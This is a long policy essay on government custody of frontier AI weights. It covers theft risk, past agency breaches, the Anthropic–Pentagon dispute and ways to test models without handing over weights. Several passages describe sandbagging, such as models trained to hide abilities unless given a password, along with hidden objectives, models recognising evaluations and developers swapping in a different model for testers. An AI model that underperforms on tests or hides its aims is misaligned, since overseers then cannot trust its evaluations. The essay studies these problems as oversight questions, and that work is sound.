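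The paper cites evidence from telephone networks, where governments had already required built-in access for wiretaps. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown eavesdroppers used the wiretapping interface in a Vodafone switch to tap the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. When the NSA tested telephone switches built for this kind of access, it found security problems in every one.

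A vault of weights would raise the same worries about a concentrated target and dishonest or outmatched keepers. Abelson and colleagues also ask what happens when one government can demand access and others then demand it too. A developer that sells its model in Britain, France and the United States might have to give a copy to each government. If each of the three agencies had a 3% risk, the total risk in the example would rise from 7.85% with one agency to 13.3%.

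The analogy with key escrow is weaker in other respects. Key escrow would have changed the products that everybody used, and it would have had to work for hundreds of thousands of software developers and thousands of police forces. Handing over weights involves a few companies and perhaps one agency, and it doesn't change how a customer's chatbot works. A stolen master key could also expose years of private messages from millions of people, whereas a stolen weight file exposes one version of one model.

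The biggest difference from key escrow for the police is speed. Security engineers normally keep a very valuable key offline or split it among several holders, but the police wanted access too quickly for that. An escrow agency rarely needs weights so quickly, so the developer can encrypt the file before depositing it and leave the key with somebody else, such as a court. A thief then has to steal both the file and the key. If each theft has a 3% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that both succeed is 0.09%, and the total risk, including the developer's own 5% risk of theft, comes to about 5.1%. This doesn't help an agency that wants to test the model, because it has to decrypt the weights to run them.

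The theft of model weights is in one way worse than the theft of encryption keys, because the owner can replace a stolen key to protect later messages but can't do anything about a stolen copy of a model.

*Keys under doormats* is a good warning against a permanent, unencrypted store of weights that many officials can reach quickly. Its argument is much weaker against a short loan for testing or an encrypted deposit.

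### What a government can offer

The most serious argument for custody is that private companies can't defend themselves against the best spy services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that stopping a determined state may be impossible without government assistance. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that stopping such a state would take a level of security never seen before. It describes wartime Los Alamos, a town on no map, where scientists' families arrived under code names.

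A government can help a developer protect its weights without holding a copy. It can vet the developer's staff, warn the developer about particular spies and test its defences by attacking them. A developer could also rent space in one of the state-owned data centres that IFP proposes and keep control of its weights. That would move the existing copy to a safer building without creating a second one.

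Government ownership would not by itself solve many of the security problems involved. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the Gladstone report on which Arnold relied, treats hardware suppliers, software suppliers, personnel and energy as separate security problems for a state-backed project, and a private developer faces all four too. The state can use more money and legal power to address them, but it would probably buy many of the same chips.

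Independent testing is a better reason to hold a copy, at least briefly. With the weights on its own machines, an agency can run tests that the developer can't watch or prepare for. It can also fine-tune the model to find out what a thief could make it do. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, from the Federation of American Scientists, includes an argument for giving such work to federally funded research centres. The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. That makes them more independent than an auditor whom the developer pays, but a centre with its own copy is one more place from which the weights could be stolen. Evaluators can do much of the same testing on the developer's machines.

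By August, the White House had reportedly completed a framework for the voluntary tests under the June 2026 order but had not published its contents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, or how often, developers hand over weights under it.

Continuity is the remaining argument. If a developer goes bankrupt, hospitals and agencies that depend on its model could lose it overnight, and a company that can't pay its guards may not protect its weights for long. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning failed AI companies into national laboratories under democratic control. (Bruce Schneier, whose blog published the essay, was one of the authors of *Keys under doormats*. The two positions are compatible, since a government that takes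 over a failed company doesn't need a copy while the company is healthy.)

The essay also notes that frontier models lose their value within months, as newer ones appear. So the weights alone would keep a service going for a while, but staff, chips and money would matter more after that. An encrypted deposit is enough for emergencies. A law that let officials take control of a failing developer's data centre would serve the same purpose without any deposit, provided they arrived while the site was still guarded.

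### One national project

Some people want the state to do more than keep a copy. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work. A single project could remove the extra copies instead of adding to them, so the arithmetic above doesn't count against it.

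*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that it is unclear whether a single project would make theft more or less likely overall. One project would have fewer separate systems that could fail, more money for protection and access to the government's best security. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a rival might attack earlier, before the defences were ready.

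That verdict looks a little too cautious on the example's numbers. A foreign state that wants a frontier model needs to steal from only one of the five developers, and at a 5% risk for each, it has a 22.6% chance of succeeding in a year. If a single project started at 3% and its prominence tripled the risk to 9%, it would still be much safer than the five companies together.

The comparison is less favourable to a single project if the government protects all five companies. Forethought suggests that the government could provide strong security to several projects or require it of them. If each company had a 1% chance of losing its model, the chance of losing at least one would be 4.9%, which is lower than the single project's risk if that is 9%, but higher if it is 3%. To match 3%, each company's risk would have to fall to about 0.6%. These figures again assume that the thefts are independent.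 If a spy service that could steal from one company could steal from them all, five companies would be hardly more exposed than one.

Merging doesn't reduce every risk either. Forethought points out that some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, regardless of the number of projects. Suppose five companies each give 20 people access to their weights, and each person has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure. The chance of at least one failure among the 100 people is 9.5%. If a national project employs all 100 and gives them the same access, the chance is still 9.5%, but a failure would now expose the only project. Merging reduces this risk only if fewer people have access.

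Better security also stops weaker thieves first, while China has the most resources and would have the strongest motive to steal from an American national project. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to limit the spread of dangerous models in general than to prevent Chinese theft. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the more Washington justifies controls on China by the military dangers of AI, the more reason Beijing has to see American developers as part of a national-security project. Openly nationalizing those developers would leave Beijing in no doubt that they were part of one.

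Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate too much power, a separate concern from theft. But some remedies for that concentration would again put copies of the weights in more places. An appendix to a forum version of its essay *Should there be just one western AGI project?* suggests requiring the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation used for its best model. Thieves could then steal those weights from any buyer as well, although they would get a weaker model.

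A complete takeover may be unlikely. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might come to control AI developers, calls comparisons with the Manhattan Project unrealistic for an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. It predicts that the government will take control gradually as its security concerns grow. If that is right, officials will probably ask for copies of the weights long before they could take the originals. The risk in the example would then be 7.85%, or a little over 5% if officials deleted each copy after two weeks.

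## How governments have kept comparable secrets

The examples used an invented number, 3%, for the yearly risk of theft from a government agency. No public record shows how well any agency guards model weights. The closest evidence comes from other government files that are digital, easy to copy, valuable to a rival and used daily by many staff. American agencies lost at least three large collections of such files between 2013 and 2016.

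### Files on 22 million people

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the U.S. government's human-resources agency, used to keep the background-check files on people who needed a security clearance. The forms for these checks ask about debts, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts, so a spy service could use the answers to choose whom to recruit or blackmail. In 2015 OPM announced that intruders had taken background records on 21.5 million people, personnel files on 4.2 million and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. Because these groups overlap, the total was about 22.1 million people.

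*The OPM Data Breach*, a 2016 report by Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee, reconstructs the theft of background and personnel files from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In March 2014 the Department of Homeland Security told OPM that an intruder was in its network. OPM watched the intruder for two months and expelled them in late May, but missed a second intruder who had got in on 7 May with a contractor's password. The second intruder copied the background files over the summer and the personnel files in December. OPM noticed in April 2015, about 11 months after the second break-in. In that time, a thief could copy three terabytes even through a link capped at 1 megabit per second.

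OPM's inspector general had warned about the agency's security since 2005. The House staff concluded that basic measures, such as a second proof of identity at login, could have delayed or reduced the theft and might have prevented it. American officials blamed China. OPM's director resigned, and the government later moved the background checks to the Defense Department. The stolen files will stay useful for decades because people can't change their fingerprints or their past, whereas a stolen model falls behind the most advanced models within months.

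### Hacking tools that others reused

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, lost hacking tools, which are more like model weights because anyone who has the files can run them. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so the thief may have had them for up to three years. The NSA has never publicly explained how it lost them, and prosecutors haven't charged anyone with the leak.

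In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into computers that run Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May hackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands a ransom. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack affected at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, and the health service identified 6,912 cancelled appointments. A month later hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program that also used EternalBlue. The White House blamed the Russian military and said the attack caused billions of dollars of damage.

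Most of that harm fell on people who had nothing to do with the NSA. An agency's secrets can therefore create the same externality as a developer's. The NSA had one advantage over a developer that loses its weights, because EternalBlue stopped working on any computer with Microsoft's patch installed.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a huge collection of the agency's documents and gave many of them to journalists. In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA still hadn't fully introduced software to monitor the users with the most access to its systems, and hadn't effectively reduced their number. That same month, the FBI arrested another NSA contractor, Harold Martin. Prosecutors said he had taken home up to 50 terabytes of material over about two decades, but they didn't accuse him of giving it to anyone.

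The CIA's loss is better documented. In March 2017 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing files on the CIA's hacking tools under the name "Vault 7". An employee had copied them in the spring of 2016. An internal task force reported in October 2017 that the employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The upper figure equals 34 copies of the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter. The system kept poor records of what its users did, which is why the range is so wide and why the CIA didn't notice the loss until WikiLeaks announced it. The task force thought the agency might still not have known if the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign state.

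It also found that users shared administrator passwords and could access old data indefinitely, and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The unit had put building new tools ahead of securing its own systems, and former employees have said much the same about AI developers. A developer with these habits would struggle to claim SL2. A court sentenced the employee, Joshua Schulte, to 40 years in prison in 2024, partly for unrelated crimes.

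### Where the weights might go

The Energy Department's record is a more direct test, because S. 2938 would let the department collect weights and one of its laboratories already runs OpenAI's o3. In July 2025 hackers used a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software, to break into organisations around the world. The department said the attacks began affecting it on 18 July and reached the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos. Microsoft attributed the wider campaign to three groups based in China, two of them working for the state.

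The department said the intruders affected only a very small number of systems, partly because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud version, which didn't have the flaw. It disclosed the intrusion within days. No public report says the intruders reached classified data, and they presumably couldn't reach the o3 weights at Los Alamos, which were on a classified network. This seems like a reasonably good result for the department and a good reason to keep weights off its ordinary office network.

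The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, fared worse in 2023, when hackers linked to China read the email of its secretary, Gina Raimondo. They had access to officials' mailboxes for at least six weeks. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, reported in 2024 that the hackers had forged login passes with a secret Microsoft signing key, a small and extremely valuable file. The company didn't know how or when it had lost the key. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, because it paid for extra logs and had written its own alarm.

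### Secrets that lasted

States have also kept large secrets for a long time. Nearly 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British centre that broke German ciphers in the Second World War. Britain kept the secret from Germany, where it mattered most, and Germany went on using its Enigma machines until the end of the war. The British public learned the full story only in 1974. But John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union, an ally that soon became a rival.

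GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, kept a smaller secret more completely. In 1973 its mathematician Clifford Cocks devised a form of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. Very few people had to know about it, and nobody had to use it to run a service. GCHQ revealed the work in 1997, but three researchers in the United States had published an equivalent method in 1977, so the 24 years of secrecy gave Britain about four years' lead over the public.

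The American atomic bomb project had stronger secrecy than any AI developer could manage. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. The army censored letters and ran its own counterintelligence. But the scientists at Los Alamos persuaded the army to let them discuss their work with each other, because strict separation would have slowed the design. One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, whom American officials had accepted on Britain's assurance. In June 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

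The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, had been spying for the Soviets since 1941. He confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers read wartime Soviet telegrams that pointed to him. In 1951 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and three other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. A second Los Alamos physicist, Theodore Hall, also passed on details of the bomb, but the public did not learn about him until the 1990s.

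Even with the stolen bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors, so the design only saved it time, whereas a thief with enough chips can run stolen model weights at once. The lesson about insiders applies more directly to AI. Fences and censors did little against someone who was entitled to read the documents, and the scientists shared information widely for the same reason that AI researchers give today.

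### What the public never hears

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. They are known because something went wrong and became public, and no list of successes can include a secret that an agency is still keeping. The list of failures would probably omit the Vault 7 files too if WikiLeaks hadn't published them.

The same problem affects firms, but probably not to the same extent. Inspectors general, congressional committees and courts have published a great deal about agencies' failures, but under the state laws now in force, a developer would rarely have to tell anyone if a spy service quietly stole its weights. Suppose that agencies and developers each guard 100 comparable secrets and each lose 10. If the public hears about six of the agencies' losses and two of the developers', agencies will appear to lose secrets three times as often.

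About 4.2 million Americans held or were eligible for a security clearance in 2019. If each of them had the 0.1% yearly risk of failure that we invented for people with access to weights in the earlier examples, there would be about 4,200 failures a year. The public hears of only a handful. Either cleared staff are much more reliable than that figure implies, or most of their failures are minor or stay hidden. Both explanations are plausible, and they have opposite implications for a government vault.

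In these cases, agencies with large budgets and strong reasons for secrecy made elementary mistakes and took a year or more to notice them. Government custody therefore does not by itself make weights safe, though the cases don't show that the weights would be safer with a developer.

### Who has more reason to guard the file

Without reliable failure rates, the next best evidence is what each side gains from good security and what it can do about bad security.

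| | Government agency | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for a breach | Taxpayers and the people harmed | Shareholders in part, and the people harmed |
| Who faces punishment | The leaker, sometimes the agency's head | The thief, sometimes managers |
| Pay and skills | Legal limits on pay, long experience of secrecy | Very high pay, little experience of foreign spies |
| Vetting | Access to government records, often slow | Private background checks |
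| Counterintelligence | Its own spies and intercepts, or another agency's | Mostly warnings from the government |
| Speed of repair | Quick under an emergency order, slow for old systems | Quick if managers accept the cost |
| Outside scrutiny | Inspectors general, auditors and Congress, with less access to spy agencies | Little until mandatory audits begin |

A breach costs an agency less than it costs a company. In 2022 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and a contractor settled a lawsuit over the stolen files for $63 million, less than $3 for each person affected, and taxpayers covered most of it. OPM lost no customers, because applicants for security clearances couldn't go elsewhere. An AI developer can lose business after a theft, but the economics of company security suggest that it will still ignore much of the harm to everyone else.

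Personal penalties make up for some of this. OPM's director resigned within three months of the discovery, and Schulte's sentence is a severe warning to other leakers. But it is harder to punish a manager for a slow decline in security. OPM's inspector general repeated similar warnings for about a decade, under several directors, and the one who resigned had served for less than two years.

Agencies also have trouble hiring. Most federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, far below what an AI developer can offer a good security engineer. The best-known spy agencies attract people who want to do work that is illegal anywhere else, but an office that stores other people's models would have less to offer them.

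The state has a clear advantage over a company in vetting and counterintelligence. It can compare an applicant's answers with police and intelligence records. It may also intercept a foreign service's messages, as it did with the telegrams that exposed Fuchs. But Fuchs, Snowden, Martin and Schulte all passed official checks. Vetting can exclude people with an obvious problem, but it is much less reliable at predicting what an employee will do after a quarrel with a manager or a change of political opinion.

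Government agencies can be faster or slower than private companies at fixing security weaknesses. When the SharePoint flaw became known in July 2025, CISA gave civilian agencies one day to address it, and no private company faced a similar order. Replacing an old system takes an agency far longer, because it needs funding from Congress and a contract. A developer can rebuild its network without outside approval, but doing so may delay its next model.

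Outside scrutiny has been better at finding faults in agencies than at getting those faults fixed. It is also weakest where the secrets are most valuable. Congress exempted intelligence agencies from many of the cybersecurity rules that bind civilian ones, assuming they would do better on their own. The public saw the CIA task force's report only in 2020, when Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version. A government can also remove its critics. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the board that had investigated the Microsoft intrusion.

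None of this supports the extra-copy calculation's assumption that an agency is safer than a developer. A small, specialised facility with cleared staff would probably be safer against spies than a developer's ordinary research network. But a general-purpose department, like the one whose chemical-security website an intruder entered in 2024, might well be less safe.

### When the state wants to use the model

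An agency that wants to use a model, not just store it, faces the same conflict between security and convenience as a developer. It may guard the weights more carefully because it relies on them, but it also cares about what the model will and won't do. In 2026 this led to a public dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department demanded that it and its contractors be allowed to use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous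 warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law didn't account for the surveillance AI made possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk.

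The government gave several reasons. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The memo also cited the company's criticism of the department in the press. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during a live operation. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that supports the administration, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that commanders cannot be sure they can rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

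That is a reasonable worry about a tool that soldiers depend on, but the memo's technical claim was much weaker. Nobody disputes that Anthropic can't reach, alter or shut down a copy of Claude once it is running on the department's systems, or see what users ask it. The government eventually dropped the claim that Anthropic could do these things, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

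So the department already had a model running where its developer couldn't interfere, although a contractor or cloud company may have held the file. It still wasn't satisfied, partly because the refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude were stored in the weights. The dispute was about contract terms, not theft, but it suggests that a state with custody of a model might want to retrain it or ask for a version that refuses less, which a thief would also prefer.

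### Two designations, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts disagreed about the results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also held that the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not apply to the company. The court doubted that officials feared Anthropic. Hegseth had threatened to compel the company's services days before he called it a risk. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close here" on a contract. By April, according to news reports that the court cites, the NSA was beginning to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

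The court's evidence is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of sabotage, though some of this may have a less damning explanation. The NSA may want a hacking model while other officials worry about depending on its maker.

The department won under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but they said the law applies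 to what the company does, whatever its reasons. The dissenting judge thought that this law also required malicious intent.

The majority also excused the department for skipping the notice the law requires before a designation, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It didn't want judges managing "how, and through whom, the Department of War secures vital AI technology" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

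The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. The other designation remains blocked, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), and other federal agencies may still buy from Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later. Morse expected the court to grant it, because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

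If the majority's reading stands, it could affect many developers besides Anthropic. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a department that wants a model to do more could call those refusals a supply chain risk.

### The order on Claude Fable 5

The export-control order of 12 June reflects a different state interest: deciding who else may use a model. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq (2026). The government said a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that CNN identified the partner as Amazon and that Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, says instead that Commerce never explained the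 order. Both accounts could be partly right if officials described the flaw without giving a full legal justification.

The order concerned misuse through the service and did nothing to protect the weight files from a break-in. It required Anthropic to cut off foreign employees as well as foreign customers. If such an order lasted, fewer people would have access to the model, but the company could also lose some of the engineers who keep it secure.

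On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations, and four days later it lifted its export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his staff had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. That sounds very much like licensing, although the President's order of 2 June had ruled out a mandatory licence. Anthropic added filters against harmful hacking requests. It also promised to give the government access to models before release and information about misuse, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

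At the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", CNA reports. Legion, a legal technology company, sued over the export order after its Canadian teams lost access to the models.

Officials had a defensible reason to act quickly if they believed that foreign hackers could get around the safeguards. Their action still creates a problem for weight security, because the same department runs CAISI, and several inspection proposals would have developers report their weaknesses to CAISI. A developer whose best product was shut down within 90 minutes over a reported flaw may hesitate to volunteer the next one. Congress could reduce that fear by limiting how other officials may use security reports, as the AI Incident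 Reporting Act would, and by keeping the people who inspect weights separate from those who buy models or decide who may use them.

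## Testing and protecting models without a government copy

A government that tests a model mostly needs its answers, which take up far less space than its weights. If an agency gives the trillion-parameter model 10,000 tasks and the model writes 100,000 tokens on each, the text takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bytes per token. A link capped at 1 megabit per second can carry that in about nine hours, compared with 93 days for the weights. A developer can therefore let officials test a model thoroughly without raising the cap that protects the weights.

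### What a tester has to reach

| What the government wants to know | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| What can a customer get out of the product? | An ordinary account |
| What can the model do without safeguards? | A version that doesn't refuse, with the filters off |
| What could a thief turn it into? | Permission to train it further |
| Is it hiding an ability or an aim? | Its internal calculations, checkpoints and training data |
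| Could somebody steal it? | The developer's buildings, networks and staff, but not the model |

A tester with an ordinary account can't tell whether a model that won't describe a nerve agent is unable to or is refusing. Testers therefore ask for a version without refusals. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

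Even that version may perform below its full ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and three colleagues trained models to perform well only when a question contained a password and to act like weaker models otherwise. Fine-tuning on a small number of good answers often restored the hidden ability. A government tester can fine-tune a model in the same way on the developer's machines. Ten million tokens of examples take up 40 megabytes, and training an adapter on them takes roughly 42 chip-hours, usually spread over many chips. The adapter stays with the developer, who should delete it after the test.

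A model's hidden objectives may be harder to find without access to its weights. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only question the model failed. Four teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights did.

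This kind of study produces too much data to send over the capped link. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, recording them takes 1.6 megabytes per token, which the link would need 13 seconds to send. The analysis therefore has to run beside the model, with only the conclusions sent out of the building.

### Remote accounts and visits

Remote access is the easiest to arrange. The developer loads the unreleased model on separate machines and gives the testers accounts that bypass its filters. The testers send questions over an encrypted connection and get back only answers. They can learn how the model behaves, but they have to rely on the developer to tell them which model they are testing.

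The developer may also see the test questions and can then train its next model to pass. That makes remote access a poor choice for secret tests, such as questions drawn from nuclear weapon designs. Testers' accounts also need guarding, because a spy with a tester's password could use the unfiltered model without stealing it, much as outsiders used Mythos through a contractor's access.

Testers who travel to the developer can check more. They can choose a checkpoint from the store, watch staff load it and question it through the same restricted program that the researchers use. If the program allows it, they can also fine-tune the model and study its internal calculations. However, the developer has to reveal some of its trade secrets to outsiders, and the testers still have to enter their questions on the developer's machines.

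Private assessors were starting to work this way by late 2026. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that let them use checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires. Goodfire will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. These assessors have deeper access than a remote account gives, but OpenAI chose them and can decide what each one needs.

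### A machine that neither side can open alone

Sometimes the developer won't release its weights and the agency won't reveal its test questions. Confidential computing, which seals off part of a chip from the rest of the machine, could let them run the test anyway.

The developer and the agency first agree on a small testing program, and both inspect its code. The chip loads the program, calculates its hash and signs the hash with the key its manufacturer built in. Each side checks the signature. The developer then sends the key that decrypts the weights, and the agency sends the key that decrypts its questions. Both keys can be read only inside the sealed area. The program runs the test, releases the agreed scores and erases the rest.

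If everything works, the signature proves that the approved program ran on a genuine chip with a particular weight file. The agency never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions. But a mistake in the program could leak either, and both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Security also depends on who has the machine. In October 2025 university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the secret keys that Intel processors use to prove they are genuine. Anyone with such a key can fake that proof. A developer that keeps the machine in its own building might use this method to deceive the agency. If the agency has the machine instead, the agency or a spy who works there might use a similar attack to get the weights. A locked cage that opens only with keys from both the developer and the agency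 would help. So would a neutral site, though it would be another place to guard.

AI chips that support confidential computing are already on sale, but the complete arrangement is still at the pilot stage. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested it with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, using a small public model in place of a secret one. Doing the same for a frontier model is much harder because it runs on many chips at once, and every chip and the links between them must be protected. In 2026 IAPS was still asking the White House to prioritise research on confidential computing and tamper-resistant hardware, which suggests that it doesn't consider either one finished.

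### Proving which model it was

A cryptographic commitment is a simpler tool. Before the test, the developer gives the agency a hash of the weight file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, but the developer can't later substitute a different file without the agency noticing, because the hashes wouldn't match. The developer can commit to the model's instructions in the same way. Since instructions are short enough to guess, it first adds a long random number so that nobody can identify them by hashing likely candidates.

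The hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show that this file produced the test answers or that customers are using it. The developer may also serve a compressed copy, which has a different hash. To link the two files, an inspector can repeat the compression on the developer's machine and check that it produces the same compressed file.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove that the committed weights produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. The 2024 zkLLM paper reported that its system could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 19 hours for each run. That is far too slow for a test of 10,000 tasks, though perhaps acceptable for a handful of important answers.

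Rerunning a sample of the model's answers takes less computing than rerunning all of them. The developer keeps a record of live questions and answers, and an inspector picks some at random and reruns them on the committed weights, inside the developer's building. If 1% of the answers came from another model, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so rerunning a question on the same weights can give a slightly different result, and the inspector has to allow for that. Using live questions also raises privacy concerns for customers, which the inspector could avoid by planting their own questions.

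Hashes are mature technology. Engineers also know how to do reruns, but no government seems to have made them routine. Proofs for frontier models are still being researched.

### When the tester gets a different model

A developer can show the wrong model to testers who work on its machines. It could load a weaker or more obedient version for the test, or write software that recognises the testers' accounts and switches models. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

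AI has milder examples. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model in a popular public ranking after tuning it for conversation, but the version people could download was different. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but many readers of the ranking missed that. Some substitutions are only attempts to save money. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 online services that offered Llama models in 2024, 11 gave answers whose pattern differed from that of Meta's published weights.

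A government copy stops the developer from switching models during a test or watching how it goes, so supporters of custody might conclude that an agency needs one. But the developer chooses which file to hand over, and it could deliver the obedient version on a drive as easily as it could load it on a server. Officials would still have to check the live service to find out whether the copy matches what customers use. A copy also doesn't stop models from recognising tests. IAPS notes that models are increasingly aware of evaluations, and they can presumably notice one in a government laboratory too.

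The better response is to check the model at several points. The developer commits to the model file before the test, and on-site testers watch it load. After release, the agency opens ordinary accounts under other names and gives the public model the same harmless tasks as the tested version. If the tested version solved 60% of them and the public one can solve 70%, the agency would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 350 tasks for each. Researchers caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating similarly, by measuring exhaust on the road instead of in the laboratory.

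This works less well for a model that a company uses only internally, since outsiders can't open an account. The agency then depends on visits, access logs and employees who report a deception. A determined developer could still fool the agency for a while, but many engineers would have to know, and a law could make the penalty for lying much worse than the consequences of a bad test result. A more ordinary problem remains, which is that a developer may honestly show the right model and then update it the following week.

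### Who could do the testing

An agency that lacks the staff for this could send people from a federally funded research centre. These non-profit organisations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the American government. They already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon designate such centres as assessors. Under the current review, the director of the NSA sets the threshold for a dangerous model and judges which models cross it, and no outsider checks for mistakes. The centres would give a second opinion, and officials would still make the final decision.

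A second opinion is useful, although it doesn't prove which file the developer loaded. The centres are more independent of developers than of the Pentagon, which funds several of them. If they work on the developer's machines, the weights are about as safe as they would be with government testers. The centres are well established, but nothing public indicates that any of them has been given this role.

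### How CAISI and the British institute get access

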